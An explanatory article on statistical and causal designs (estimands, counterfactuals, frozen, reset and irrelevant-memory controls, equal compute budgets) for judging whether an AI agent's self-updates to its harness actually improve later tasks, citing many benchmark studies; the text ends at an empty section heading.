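# Statistical designs for judging whether an agent's self-update helped later tasks

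## What is a self-update, and why is comparing before and after not enough?

A self-update is a change that an AI agent makes to its own instructions, memory, tools or code and that persists into later tasks. For example, a coding agent that keeps making the same mistake may write itself a note about it and read that note at the start of every later job. Products that work this way are already in use, and their operators want to know whether the changes help. Doctors ask the same question about drugs, and statisticians have spent about a century designing experiments that can answer it. Much of that work applies to agents, but it usually needs adjustment because an agent keeps changing while people measure it.

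### What an agent consists of

An agent is a language model together with its harness, acting on tasks over many steps. The language model is a program that reads text and produces more text. On its own, it cannot open a file or remember earlier tasks. The harness is the software that puts the task into the model's input, runs the commands the model writes, feeds back the results and eventually stops. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that control robots, counts all the software outside the model as harness and treats the robot's body as a separate part. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more concrete list of what the harness contains: the system prompt (standing instructions that come before every task), the accumulated memory, the skill libraries and the control code that connects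 them.

These parts matter a good deal. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites a sixfold performance gap on one benchmark between different harnesses around the same model.

The agents discussed here learn by changing only the harness and leave the model as it was. They could also learn by training the model further, but retraining after every session costs too much, and training on a handful of recent interactions tends to erode the model's general abilities, as Chen and colleagues point out. An edit to the harness costs little and takes effect on the next task.

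*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counts a change as a self-update only if a later run loads it. It includes learning a reusable procedure but excludes routine bookkeeping, such as adding lines to a log or shortening a long conversation by a fixed rule. It also separates two terms that people often use interchangeably. "Self-evolution" is the process of updating, and "self-improvement" is a gain that somebody has established by comparison, so an agent can update itself many times without any established improvement.

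Persistent state is whatever one task leaves behind for the next, which includes files in the agent's workspace as well as updates and the other contents of the harness. *EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around persistent state. In one of its task streams (the ordered sequences of tasks that an agent meets), the agent first cleans time-series data and later makes a forecast from it. The forecasting task starts in an empty directory, and the data exist only where the earlier task put them. An agent that cleaned the data badly will do badly at the forecast, however good its skills are by then.

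### One update cycle

Most self-updating agents repeat a similar loop. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one in enough detail to follow, using a coding agent and the 89 command-line tasks in the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark.

The agent first attempts the tasks, twice each in the main run. Every attempt leaves a trace, which Anthropic defines as the complete record of an attempt, including its tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. Another agent reads the traces and writes a report for each task on why the attempts failed or succeeded. An editing agent then uses the reports to change the harness. It might rewrite the prompt, add a tool or put a lesson into long-term memory. With each edit, it records which tasks it expects the edit to fix and which ones it might break.

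Then the system has to accept or reject the change. Here that happens after the fact: the coding agent attempts all the tasks again with the edited harness, the system compares the results with the predictions, and it rolls back the edits that did not work. Whatever survives becomes the starting point for the next round. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a similar loop with the check placed earlier, so that a critic and a fixed rule either ship a candidate edit or turn it down before the agent adopts it. (How strict such a rule ought to be is a statistical problem in its own right.)

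The editing agent's own forecasts are not a reliable substitute for measuring an edit's effects. Lin and colleagues checked those forecasts over nine rounds. About a third of the tasks that the agent expected to fix did start passing, which is roughly five times better than guessing. The agent could explain why an edit should help, but it had predicted only about one in nine of the tasks that got worse.

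Other systems use variations of this loop. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the agent retrieves the lessons most relevant to each new task from a memory bank, then adds new lessons from both successes and failures. The agent in *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) keeps a library of skills, each a folder containing a page of step-by-step instructions that the agent opens when it judges the skill worth reading. In Lee and colleagues' system, a coding agent searches over whole harness programs, reading the code, scores and traces of earlier candidates before it writes new ones. A typical run covers about 60 candidates. Among commercial and open products, Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* writes skills from experience and refines them during use. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and curates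 its memory.

Chen, Lu and colleagues ran five agent frameworks through their linked task streams and concluded that updates to persistent state do not necessarily improve later performance.

### A coding agent and its hundred tasks

Suppose a coding agent works through 100 tasks for the same software team. After task 40, it reviews its traces and finds that it often declares a task finished without running the tests. It writes a skill with the instruction to run the tests before finishing. The skill stays in the harness from task 41 onwards, and the agent makes no other changes.

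LangChain, which makes software for building agents, found that this mistake was the most common failure of its own coding agent. The agent would write a solution, reread the code, decide that it looked fine and stop. LangChain's *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* describes the remedy, control code that intercepts the agent as it tries to exit and reminds it to check its work. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) also use forgotten unit tests as their example of a failure worth watching for.

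In the invented case, the agent solves 28 of the first 40 tasks (70%) and 36 of the remaining 60 (60%). Anyone who compares the two rates will see a drop of 10 percentage points right after the new skill was added, and may well delete the skill.

Now suppose an otherwise identical copy of the agent that never got the skill had faced the same last 60 tasks. It would have solved 52% of them, or about 31.

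| | Tasks 1–40 | Tasks 41–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that adds the skill after task 40 | 70% | 60% |
| Copy that never adds it | 70% | 52% |

The agent with the skill scored 8 points higher than the copy without it, which is about five more tasks solved. The later tasks were harder, and without the skill the agent's score would have dropped 18 points. The before-and-after change of −10 combines the effect of the skill (+8) with the effect of the harder tasks (−18), and it can't be used to separate them.

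The error can just as easily make a harmful update look helpful. If the last 60 tasks had been easy enough for the copy to solve 80% of them, and the updated agent had solved 75%, the skill would appear to have raised the agent's success rate by 5 percentage points when it had actually lowered it by 5.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tracked an agent with no memory through sets of web-browsing tasks in their default order, which runs from easy to hard. On two of these sets, its success rate fell from around 75% to below 40%, even though the agent had not updated anything. If someone had installed a useful skill halfway through, a before-and-after comparison would have made the skill look harmful.

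On a fixed benchmark, developers can give an agent the same tasks before and after an update, but an agent working for a real team rarely gets the same 60 jobs twice. LangChain's agent rose from 52.8% to 66.5% on one such benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2, with the same model throughout. But the company had changed the prompt, the control code and the amount of reasoning, so the total gain doesn't show how much the testing reminder contributed. Mullen and Gunderman describe developers who see a composite score move by a few points and don't know why.

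### The outcome nobody sees

The 52% in the example is the number that matters, but a real log would not contain it. The agent had the skill on task 41, so we can observe whether it solved the task, but not whether it would have solved it without the skill. Every task has two possible outcomes, one with the update and one without, and only one of them happens. Statisticians call the other a counterfactual. Similarly, when a patient takes a drug and recovers, nobody can observe how the same illness would have gone without treatment.

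Any claim that an update helped therefore depends on an estimate of how the agent would have done on the later tasks without it. A before-and-after comparison uses the agent's past performance as that estimate, which is fair only if nothing else relevant changed in between. The same caution applies to industry reports. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* reports that agents at the Japanese company Rakuten use memory to avoid repeating mistakes and have cut first-pass errors by 97%. To attribute that reduction to memory, a reader would have to know how many errors the same agents would have made on the same work without it.

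*MC-EvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that play Minecraft, reports that "self-improvement cannot be claimed without controls". Its comparison with agents that had no earlier experience shows why. Agents with related experience scored higher on one of three measures in a task about wood species, but lower on all three in two tasks about making tools. With only five matched runs, all of these differences could be due to chance.

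Random assignment is the standard way to get a trustworthy stand-in. In a drug trial, researchers toss a coin for each patient and give the drug to those who get heads. The toss has nothing to do with how ill a patient is, so with enough patients the two groups are alike on average in age, severity and everything else, including things no one thought to measure. The average outcome in the untreated group then estimates what the treated group's average would have been without the drug, though researchers still can't know how any one patient would have fared under the other assignment.

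An agent tends to write a new skill after a run of poor results, and such a run is usually partly bad luck. The next tasks are unlikely to be as unlucky, so results will often improve even if the skill has no effect. The timing of the update is therefore a source of error in a before-and-after comparison, even when the tasks stay the same.

An evaluator could toss a coin before each of the last 60 tasks and hide the skill from the coding agent whenever it came up tails. Comparing results between the two groups of tasks would be enough if the tasks were as independent as patients in a trial, but several things complicate the comparison.

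The effect of an update persists. If the agent can see the skill at task 41, it may run the tests, find a broken one and repair it. The repaired test is still there at task 42 even if the skill is now hidden, so task 42 doesn't cleanly show how the agent performs without the skill.

Updates also interact. If the agent later stores a memory that reminds it to check its work, the testing skill adds less. Lin and colleagues found a similar effect. Three parts of their evolved harness, each added alone, produced gains that sum to 11.1 points, but the full harness gained only 7.3, partly because several components triggered the same re-checking.

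The tasks also change over time, sometimes because of the update. A team that sees its agent testing its work may start to give it harder bugs. Even if the team doesn't do this, a lesson's value depends on which tasks come next. Many of the self-written lessons examined in *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) helped on similar tasks but hurt performance on neighbouring ones.

Scores are also noisy. When Ye and colleagues ran the same memoryless agent three times on the same 180 tasks, its best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points. That is a concern when the effect in question is 8 points on only 60 tasks. Self-updating can widen the spread because a lucky early success puts a different lesson into memory, so two runs that began with identical agents may end with quite different ones.

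## What does it mean to say that an update helped?

In the example above, the testing skill raised the coding agent's success rate by 8 percentage points over the next 60 tasks. Someone could reasonably want to know instead the effect on the very next task, the effect a month later, or the effect of letting the agent write skills at all. These effects can differ in size and even in sign. Statisticians use the term estimand for the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, and they define it before choosing a method. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) recommends the same order, so that the choice of data and analysis doesn't determine the question.

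Evaluations of agents often skip this step. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) reviewed studies of agents' tools and skills and found that the improvements they report are based on different comparisons. Two studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions about skills and both be right.

### Writing the effect down

*Time series experiments and causal estimands* (Bojinov and Shephard, 2017) develops a notation for experiments on a single unit over time, which also suits an agent working through a series of tasks. For tasks numbered t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, let wₜ be 1 if the agent installs an update just before task t, and 0 if it doesn't. Then Yₜ(w₁, …, wₜ) is the agent's chance of solving task t given that history of updates. Y depends on the whole history because updates persist, and it is a chance because the same agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next.

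After ten tasks there are 1,024 possible histories, and a log records only one of them. Most estimands compare two histories that differ in a single update. In the table, h stands for everything the agent had installed before task t.

| Estimand | Notation |
|---|---|
| Effect on the next task | D₀ = Yₜ(h, 1) − Yₜ(h, 0) |
| Effect k tasks after that | Dₖ = Yₜ₊ₖ(h, 1, …) − Yₜ₊ₖ(h, 0, …) |
| Total over a horizon of H tasks | D₀ + D₁ + … , up to H terms |
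| Effect of allowing updates at all | Yₜ(free) − Yₜ(0, 0, …, 0), averaged over the stream |

"Free" means that the agent updates whenever its own rules lead it to. The last row therefore concerns the agent's overall updating policy, and the result can be good even if several individual updates are harmful. Dividing the total by H gives the average effect per task.

Because updates interact, the effect of any one of them also depends on the history h. *Principled analysis of crossover designs* (Jiang and Ding, 2026) defines a separate effect for every possible history. In the fourth period of an experiment with two treatments, the effect of the current treatment alone has eight versions, one for each possible sequence of the three earlier treatments.

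### A gain that fades

Now suppose the skill's benefit changes over time. The skill names a particular test command, which the team gradually replaces. The effects over four successive blocks of 15 tasks are as follows.

| Block | Effect in the block (points) | Average so far (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8 | +8.0 |
| 2 | +5 | +6.5 |
| 3 | +2 | +5.0 |
| 4 | −1 | +3.5 |

A researcher who studied only the first block would recommend keeping the skill, but one who studied only the last would recommend deleting it. The mean effect over all four blocks is 3.5 points, or about two extra tasks solved out of 60. Each of these results is correct for the blocks it covers. If the effect kept falling by 3 points a block, the average would turn negative in the seventh block, so even the sign of the average effect depends on when the study stops. An operator who has reached block 4 must decide whether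 to keep the skill from now on, and the 8-point gain in block 1 has no bearing on that decision.

Something similar happens in real systems. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *SEAGym*, ran the Agentic Harness Engineering loop for five rounds on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic benchmark. After the third round, the agent scored 25.0% on questions from other subjects, 3.8 points above its starting score, but after the last round it scored zero. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) reports that ReasoningBank's score on unseen tasks also rose and then fell, though less sharply, as it collected memories from more tasks.

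Gains and losses can also change differently over time. *Adaptive Auto-Harness* (2026) compared an updating agent with a static one and checked which of them made a real attempt at each task, for instance by placing a trade. The share of tasks that only the updating agent attempted peaked early and ended at 16.4%, while the share that only the static agent attempted rose from 8.7% to 11.4%. All of these curves mix the ageing of old updates with the arrival of new ones, so they describe the effect of allowing updates but can't show how any single update aged.

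### With later updates blocked, or allowed

The dots in the formula for Dₖ hide a choice. An agent that installs the testing skill may go on to make other updates, and having the skill may change which ones it makes. The direct effect of an update is its effect with all later updates blocked:

Yₜ₊ₖ(h, 1, 0, …, 0) − Yₜ₊ₖ(h, 0, 0, …, 0)

The total effect is what happens when the agent may go on updating in both cases:

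Yₜ₊ₖ(h, 1, free) − Yₜ₊ₖ(h, 0, free)

(This "total" includes the consequences of later updates. It is separate from adding up effects over a horizon.)

Cellini, Ferreira and Rothstein (2010) met the same problem in *The Value of School Facility Investments*, a study of Californian school districts that voted on borrowing money for construction. A district that rejects one bond can pass another soon afterwards, and a district that has just passed a bond is less likely to pass another in the next four years. They therefore distinguished the effect of passing a bond when later bonds are prohibited from its effect when voters are free to decide again. The second effect equals the first plus, for each later bond, the change in that bond's probability multiplied by that bond's own effect.

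For the coding agent, suppose that the later update is a memory reminding it to check its work. Its success rates on some later block would be:

| | Without the memory | With the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Without the skill | 52% | 58% |
| With the skill | 60% | 61% |

With the memory blocked, the skill adds 8 points. When the memory is allowed, an agent without the skill keeps making the mistake and so writes the memory 70% of the time, compared with 20% for an agent with the skill. The agent with the skill then averages 60.2% and the one without it averages 56.2%. The total effect is 4 points, half the direct effect, because the agent would often have fixed the mistake with the memory if it didn't have the skill.

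The school-bond formula would give 5 points here (8 minus half of 6), which is off by a point. It assumes that a later treatment has the same effect whatever came before it, but the memory adds 6 points without the skill and only 1 with it. Updates to a harness often overlap like this, so an evaluator shouldn't expect to convert one effect into the other by simple addition.

Drug trials face this choice when patients may take extra medication. In the FDA guidance, the "treatment policy" strategy counts a patient's result whether or not the patient took the extra drug, while a "hypothetical" strategy estimates what the result would have been without it. Under the guidance, either may be the right question, but researchers should specify the hypothetical scenario, since a patient might go without extra medication because none was available or because none was needed. *Doubly Robust Estimation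 of Causal Excursion Effects in Micro-Randomized Trials* (2024) covers the equivalent choice for health apps, where later prompts either follow the trial's usual policy or stop.

An operator deciding whether to keep a skill in an agent that will continue learning needs to know the total effect, while a developer who wants to ship the skill in a fixed product needs the direct effect.

### The same update in another model, or on other tasks

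A reminder to run the tests helps a model that forgets to run them, but only gives a model that always runs them more to read. An update's effect is therefore specific to a combination of update, model and task population, and several groups have measured how much the effect varies when one of the three changes.

*Reinforcement Building* (2026) swapped harnesses between models in software-security agents. The harness built for one model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, raised the success rate of Gemma-4-31B by 24.5 points and lowered that of GPT-OSS-120B by 12.2. Gemma gained 32.2 points from the harness built for it. In *VERSE* (2026), ten harnesses evolved with a small model gave other models an average gain close to zero on software tasks. Repairs for errors that many models make, such as misquoting a shell command, seemed to carry over better than repairs for behavior specific to one model. *HarnessCompass*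 (2026), however, reports that a harness evolved only with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 70.0% to 73.8%.

The size of such differences depends partly on the scale used to measure them. In *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026), one harness added 48.8 points for the weaker model it was built on and 9.2 for a stronger one. But the stronger model already solved 84.4% of the tasks. As a share of the tasks each model had been failing, the gains were 69% for the weaker model and 59% for the stronger one.

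Changing the tasks can also reverse a result. Chen, Lu and colleagues found that one agent scored 3.46 points higher with updating than without, but 1.68 points lower when they left out one domain of tasks. When Zheng and colleagues evolved a harness with GPT-5.4, that model gained 5.5 points on unseen tasks from the same sources and lost 7.5 on tasks from other subjects. The gain was three tasks out of 55 and the loss was six out of 80, so chance could explain much of either change.

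### Writing good updates and making use of them

When an agent improves, the improvement could be due to the model that wrote the update or the model that used it. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects by using one model to solve the tasks and another, the "evolver", to write the updates. The study then varies each model in turn.

They defined three measures, all based on the pass rate, the share of tasks solved:

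- Base capability is a model's pass rate with the initial harness.
- Harness-updating is a property of an evolver. For each of three task-solving models, the researchers took the pass rate with that evolver's updates minus the base rate, and they averaged the three gains.
- Harness-benefit is a property of a task-solving model. It is the largest gain that the model got from any of three evolvers.

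The tests used three benchmarks: 500 real software issues from SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks from MCP-Atlas that require several online tools, and 86 varied tasks from SkillsBench, where the agents started with no skills. Seven models served as evolvers and six of them as task solvers.

The choice of evolver made little difference. On each benchmark, the best and worst evolvers were at most 3.1 points apart, and the ranking changed from one benchmark to the next. Qwen3-235B came first on SWE-bench Verified and last on MCP-Atlas. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model in the study, produced the largest average gain on SkillsBench, 3.8 points against 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. On one data-processing task, both models wrote a skill with the same five steps, and either version enabled Opus to solve it.

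The task-solving model mattered much more. The table gives each model's harness-benefit in points and, in brackets, the base pass rate it started from.

| Task-solving model | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +4.4 (from 3.6%) | +1.0 (from 3.6%) | +5.8 (from 0.0%) |
| Qwen3-235B | +19.3 (from 20.7%) | +4.3 (from 25.0%) | +1.1 (from 4.7%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +15.8 (from 26.2%) | +7.0 (from 28.0%) | +7.0 (from 0.0%) |
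| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +2.4 (from 66.0%) | +3.6 (from 42.4%) | +15.1 (from 5.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.8 (from 73.2%) | +3.2 (from 54.0%) | +3.5 (from 24.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +2.6 (from 74.2%) | +3.6 (from 61.0%) | +5.8 (from 25.6%) |

On the first two benchmarks, the models in the middle gained most. Lin, Wu and colleagues explain that these models have many failures left to fix and are capable enough to act on the advice, whereas strong models already solve many of the tasks and weak models use the harness badly. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in only 25% of its runs, against 96% for Opus, sometimes because it put the request in a format that the system rejected. When it did load one, it followed the instructions 14% of the time, against 76% for Opus. Its adherence also fell during a task, from 0.52 just after loading to 0.13 at the end, on a scale from 0 to 1.

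That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is patchy. The data on loading and following skills come from SkillsBench, where the pattern doesn't hold. Qwen3-32B gained as much there as Opus did, and Qwen3-235B gained least. Lack of room for improvement can't fully explain the strong models' small gains, since Opus was still failing 39% of the MCP-Atlas tasks and gained only 3.6 points.

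Harness-benefit takes the best result from three evolvers, which favours lucky results. Haiku's changes on SWE-bench Verified were −1.0, +2.4 and −0.6, which average close to zero, but its harness-benefit is +2.4. The formulas also refer to the final harness, but the researchers scored each task with the harness the agent had when it reached that task. The gains therefore estimate the average effect of allowing updates over the whole stream, and the final harness could be better or worse than they suggest.

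### What to settle before the study begins

Researchers should fix a study's horizon in advance. Otherwise, if the effect fades or grows over time, they could later choose the stopping point that makes the update look best. For the same reason, they should also fix the task population, the measure of success and the cost.

Comparing success rates with and without a skill on all the tasks, whether or not the agent opened it, avoids a bias that can arise from counting only the tasks where it did. Zhang gives an example. Suppose a skill has no effect, every run has a 50% chance of success, and the agent happens to open the skill only in runs that are going to succeed. The success rate in those runs is 100%, while separate runs of the same tasks without the skill succeed half the time, so the skill appears to add 50 percentage points.

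An average gain can hide tasks that got worse, so evaluators may want to count those as well, but a simple count will include tasks that look worse only by chance. In another of Zhang's examples, two equally good agents attempt each task three times, with a 50% chance of success on each attempt. The second agent will score lower than the first on about 34% of the tasks.

Updates also change how much computation an agent uses. In Zheng and colleagues' main run, each update took 3.9 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), on top of about 1.5 million for every task attempted. Memory can also save money. *COUNTERMEM* cut the tokens used on tasks by between 8% and 42%. An operator deciding whether to switch an update on can judge the update and its extra computation together. But to claim that the update is an efficient use of money, the operator has to compare it with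 another way of spending the same amount. Zhang cites a study by Hajimiri and colleagues in which the gains from added memory and skills often disappeared once a plain web agent could take 15 steps instead of 10.

For the coding agent, a complete estimand might be the average change in the share of this team's next 60 tasks that pass the team's own tests if the agent installs the testing skill after task 40. The agent would use the current model, remain free to make later updates, and have the same token limit per task with or without the skill.

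## What should the updated agent be compared with?

An evaluator has several ways to build a version of the coding agent without the testing skill. Each version leaves out something different along with the skill, so comparing the updated agent with each one rules out a different explanation for a higher score.

| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Frozen copy, which makes no further updates | The later tasks were easier, or files left over from earlier tasks were enough |
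| Copy reset before every task | An agent starting from nothing would have done just as well |
| Updated agent with its learned state switched off | The score came from something other than what the agent had learned |
| Same amount of irrelevant memory | Any extra text of that kind would have helped |
| Old harness with an equal computing budget | More attempts would have helped just as much |

### Frozen and reset copies

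In the invented example, the copy that solved 52% of the last 60 tasks was frozen. An evaluator has to choose when to freeze the copy. Freezing it at task 40 measures what the agent gained from updates after that point, while freezing it before the first task measures the effect of allowing updates at all.

A reset copy loses everything between tasks, including its files and past conversations. An updating agent may beat it without having learned anything, because a file it needs is still in the workspace. EvoLink-Bench, the benchmark of linked tasks from Chen, Lu and colleagues, separates the effect of updating from the effect of keeping state by running each agent under three conditions. "Reset" wipes the workspace and the agent's state before every task. "Frozen" keeps both but turns off updating. "Evolving" keeps both and lets the agent update itself after each task, if it has a way of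 doing so. The Frozen score minus the Reset score estimates the gain from keeping the workspace and state, and the Evolving score minus the Frozen score estimates the gain from updating.

The difference between these comparisons can be large. On tasks about remembering facts and rules, the agent framework OpenCode, running GPT-6.1 Terra, scored 45.3 out of 100 under Reset, 81.7 under Frozen and 87.0 under Evolving. Anyone who compared only Evolving with Reset would credit self-updating with almost 42 points, although the agent gained about 36 of them with updating switched off.

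A reset can also easily be incomplete, because some harnesses load old project notes automatically. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) requires a run without memory to have a new workspace, a new session, no shared history or caches, and an empty memory if the harness can't disable memory altogether. Nothing from the run may be carried into a later one.

An average over a whole stream includes the period when the agent is still collecting experience. In one EvoLink-Bench comparison, the Adaptive Auto-Harness framework ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on 144 practical tasks, such as programming and data analysis. Evolving beat Frozen by only 1.23 points overall, but by 13.27 points on the 30 final probes, which are unseen tasks that call for an ability the agent has practised earlier in the stream. This implies that Evolving did about 1.9 points worse than Frozen on the other 114 tasks. The probe results are more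 relevant to an operator who cares about future work.

With only thirty tasks, chance alone would typically shift a difference like this by about 13 points if each probe were a simple pass or fail and the two runs were independent. Partial credit and the use of the same tasks in both runs should reduce that figure, but Chen, Lu and colleagues had no repeated runs from which to estimate by how much. Their other frameworks provide a rough check.

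| Framework, with DeepSeek V4 Flash | Did it save updates? | Evolving minus Frozen, 144 tasks | Evolving minus Frozen, 30 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Agent | Yes | +14.77 | +16.65 |
| Adaptive Auto-Harness | Yes | +1.23 | +13.27 |
| Hermes | None recorded | +13.85 | +12.02 |
| DeepSeek Harness | Has no way to | +7.72 | +6.59 |
| OpenCode | Has no way to | +6.00 | +0.43 |

For the last two frameworks, Evolving and Frozen were effectively the same condition, yet their scores differed by 6 to 8 points over the full stream. Hermes could update itself but saved no changes in the recorded runs, and it still gained 12 points on the probes. A 13-point gap is therefore not much larger than what this set-up produced without an update. Chen, Lu and colleagues don't treat the differences as causal, partly because the runs used several software versions and their budgets weren't certified as equal.

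### Switching off what the agent has learned

Another option is to let the agent learn and then withhold what it learned. *PAST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, grades the agent twice on each later task, once with access to its state from earlier sessions and once without, keeping the prompt, tools, grader and random seed the same. It doesn't use the agent's scores from its first encounters as the baseline, since those came from different tasks. It also includes control tasks designed to expose shortcuts, memorised wording and the reuse of outdated information, and it counts a gap between the two scores as evidence of learning only if the gap is larger than these could explain.

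This control avoids running a second agent through the whole stream, but its result depends on what the switch covers. In *PAST-Bench*, "state" includes saved files as well as memories and skills, so the gap doesn't show whether the agent benefited from lessons or from leftover files. If the switch covers only the lessons, work done with their help, such as a repaired test, stays in place and can still help the agent when the lessons are off.

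A more selective version removes one piece of knowledge. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) studied agents that spent 30 hours in a world of blocks and rocks, keeping notes in memory files. The world starts with enough blocks for two towers, and most of the agents discovered that they could make more blocks by throwing a rock hard enough to shatter it. When the researchers erased every mention of this technique from one agent's notes, its average tower count over five runs fell from six to two. Its scores on three other goals didn't change, so the edit probably didn't damage its memory more generally.

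### Memory with nothing relevant in it

A memory adds text to the model's input, and that text may help for reasons unrelated to the lesson in it, such as by prompting the agent to plan more carefully. Comparing the updated agent with one given a memory of the same size and format from an irrelevant source controls for this.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used this control with agents that do machine-learning research. For each task, the agent had a dataset and usually 30 minutes to build the best prediction model it could. The researchers first compared agents that kept one session going across a series of tasks with agents that started a new session for each task. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the continuing agents led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale, but by the deadline their lead was 1.2 points. Only one of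 the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a sizeable gain in its final answers (7.6 points).

A continuing session carries over code, conversation and results as well as insights. To isolate the insights, Qin and colleagues started a new session for every task and passed information between them only through "insight cards", the agent's summaries of what it had tried, what the evidence was and when the advice might fail. One group of runs received matched cards, from earlier tasks in the same series on forecasting energy data. A second group received shuffled cards, from an unrelated series, and a third received none. The table shows the gain in the final score over runs with no cards.

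| Model | Matched cards | Shuffled cards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +14.7 | +14.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +5.0 | +4.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +0.3 | +3.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.2 | −0.8 |

Sonnet gained as much from shuffled cards, which were about other subjects, as it did from matched cards. Without that comparison, its average gain of 14.7 points from matched cards would have looked like good evidence that it had learned about energy forecasting. The results cover only four tasks in one series, and a large gain on one or two of them probably raised the average, since Sonnet's median gain from matched cards was 8.3 points.

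Relevant cards did affect how the agents worked. Three of the four models produced a better first solution with matched cards than with shuffled ones. On one task, 21 matched cards led Sonnet to a kind of forecasting model that had worked before. Sonnet had a valid solution after 9 minutes, compared with 21 minutes with shuffled cards, but its final forecast was less accurate.

Some of the shuffled cards described other forecasting problems, such as weekly health data and daily currency rates, so they may have helped by providing good general advice on forecasting. If so, the control rules out a benefit from knowledge of energy data, but not a benefit from experience.

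*VibeMemBench* (2026) replaced its agents' record of earlier coding work with a few irrelevant sentences about dumplings, the weather and a cat on a sofa. Three models scored between 0.7 and 3.4 points lower over 111 coding tasks with this passage than with no memory, and all three differences were within the range of chance. The passage didn't match the real memories in length, so this comparison tests the effect of adding some text, but not of adding as much text as a real memory contains.

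*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) found that the content of an agent's notes clearly mattered. The researchers copied agents partway through long tasks, at the point where the harness clears the model's input and the agent has to rely on its saved notes. Replacing the notes with blank ones lowered the success rate by 14.1 points, and replacing them with notes of equal length from another task lowered it by 11.5. But the original notes described the task the agent was doing, and losing them does more harm than losing a general lesson learned earlier.

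The system that stores and retrieves memories can also have its own effect on performance. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) therefore compares three versions of an agent: one without the memory system, one with the system and a neutral starting memory, and one with the system and the memory it has developed. Adding the system with the neutral memory made no detectable difference on four models, so the researchers attribute any further gain to the developed memory.

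### The old harness with the same budget

A loop that rewrites a harness over five rounds also attempts every task five times, and repeated attempts help even if the harness never changes. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave each method the same budget of five attempts per task. They tested three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revision of the 89-task Terminal-Bench 2 that repairs 28 of the tasks. All the methods started from a harness with a single command-line tool.

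Two methods left that harness unchanged. In one, the agent made five separate attempts, and in the other, each attempt revised the last. The other two methods rewrote the harness. "Harness evolution" used the Agentic Harness Engineering loop to improve one harness for all the tasks, while "harness scaling" developed a separate harness for each task. The table gives the average success rate over the three models.

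| Method | Without tests | With tests, solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 85.6% |

In the "without tests" column, the agents had only their own judgement to guide revisions and choose a final answer. In the other column, they could also use each task's automatic tests to do both. With or without tests, the best simple method beat both ways of rewriting the harness.

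With tests, harness evolution scored 11 points more than a single attempt with the original harness. A single attempt with an evolved harness succeeded only 69.7% of the time, so most of the gain came from having five tries. Harness evolution and five separate attempts differed by less than three tasks, averaged over two runs, so the study found no clear advantage for rewriting but did not show that it was reliably worse. The result was similar with a budget of ten attempts, tested only with Claude Opus 4.6, where harness scaling led by 94.4% to 93.1%.

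The comparison is arguably unfair to harness evolution. Retries cost money on every new task, while a better harness costs money once and then keeps helping. Most real jobs also don't come with tests that pick out the successful attempt. In addition, Wang and colleagues used a reduced version of the loop, with one attempt per task in each round and without the component that searches outside sources for ideas. These objections matter only if the improved harness works on new tasks, which the researchers tested separately.

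Wang and colleagues also found that rewriting the harness did win on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games whose rules the agent has to discover. Scores depend on how many actions the agent needs compared with humans. The team started from a strong harness built for these games and allowed 2,000 actions in each of 25 games.

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 43.3 | 21.1 |
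| Agent may update its memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Agent may also write skills, tools and control code | 77.5 | 38.2 |

The agents wrote small programs, for example to compare two frames of a game, and ran each one about ten times. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions when it could update only its memory, and all six in 256 actions when it could also write tools.

The budget counted only moves in the game, so the agents could write tools and think without using any of it. Part of the gain may come from this extra computation. On five longer games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, Wang and colleagues matched the methods by time, allowing 12 hours each. The gains were smaller, from 48.3 to 54.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4. In both sets of games, harness scaling, which adapts to one game at a time, did best. These experiments show that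 an agent can build itself useful tools for the game it is playing, but they don't test whether those tools would help in the next game.

### Why the verdict needs new tasks

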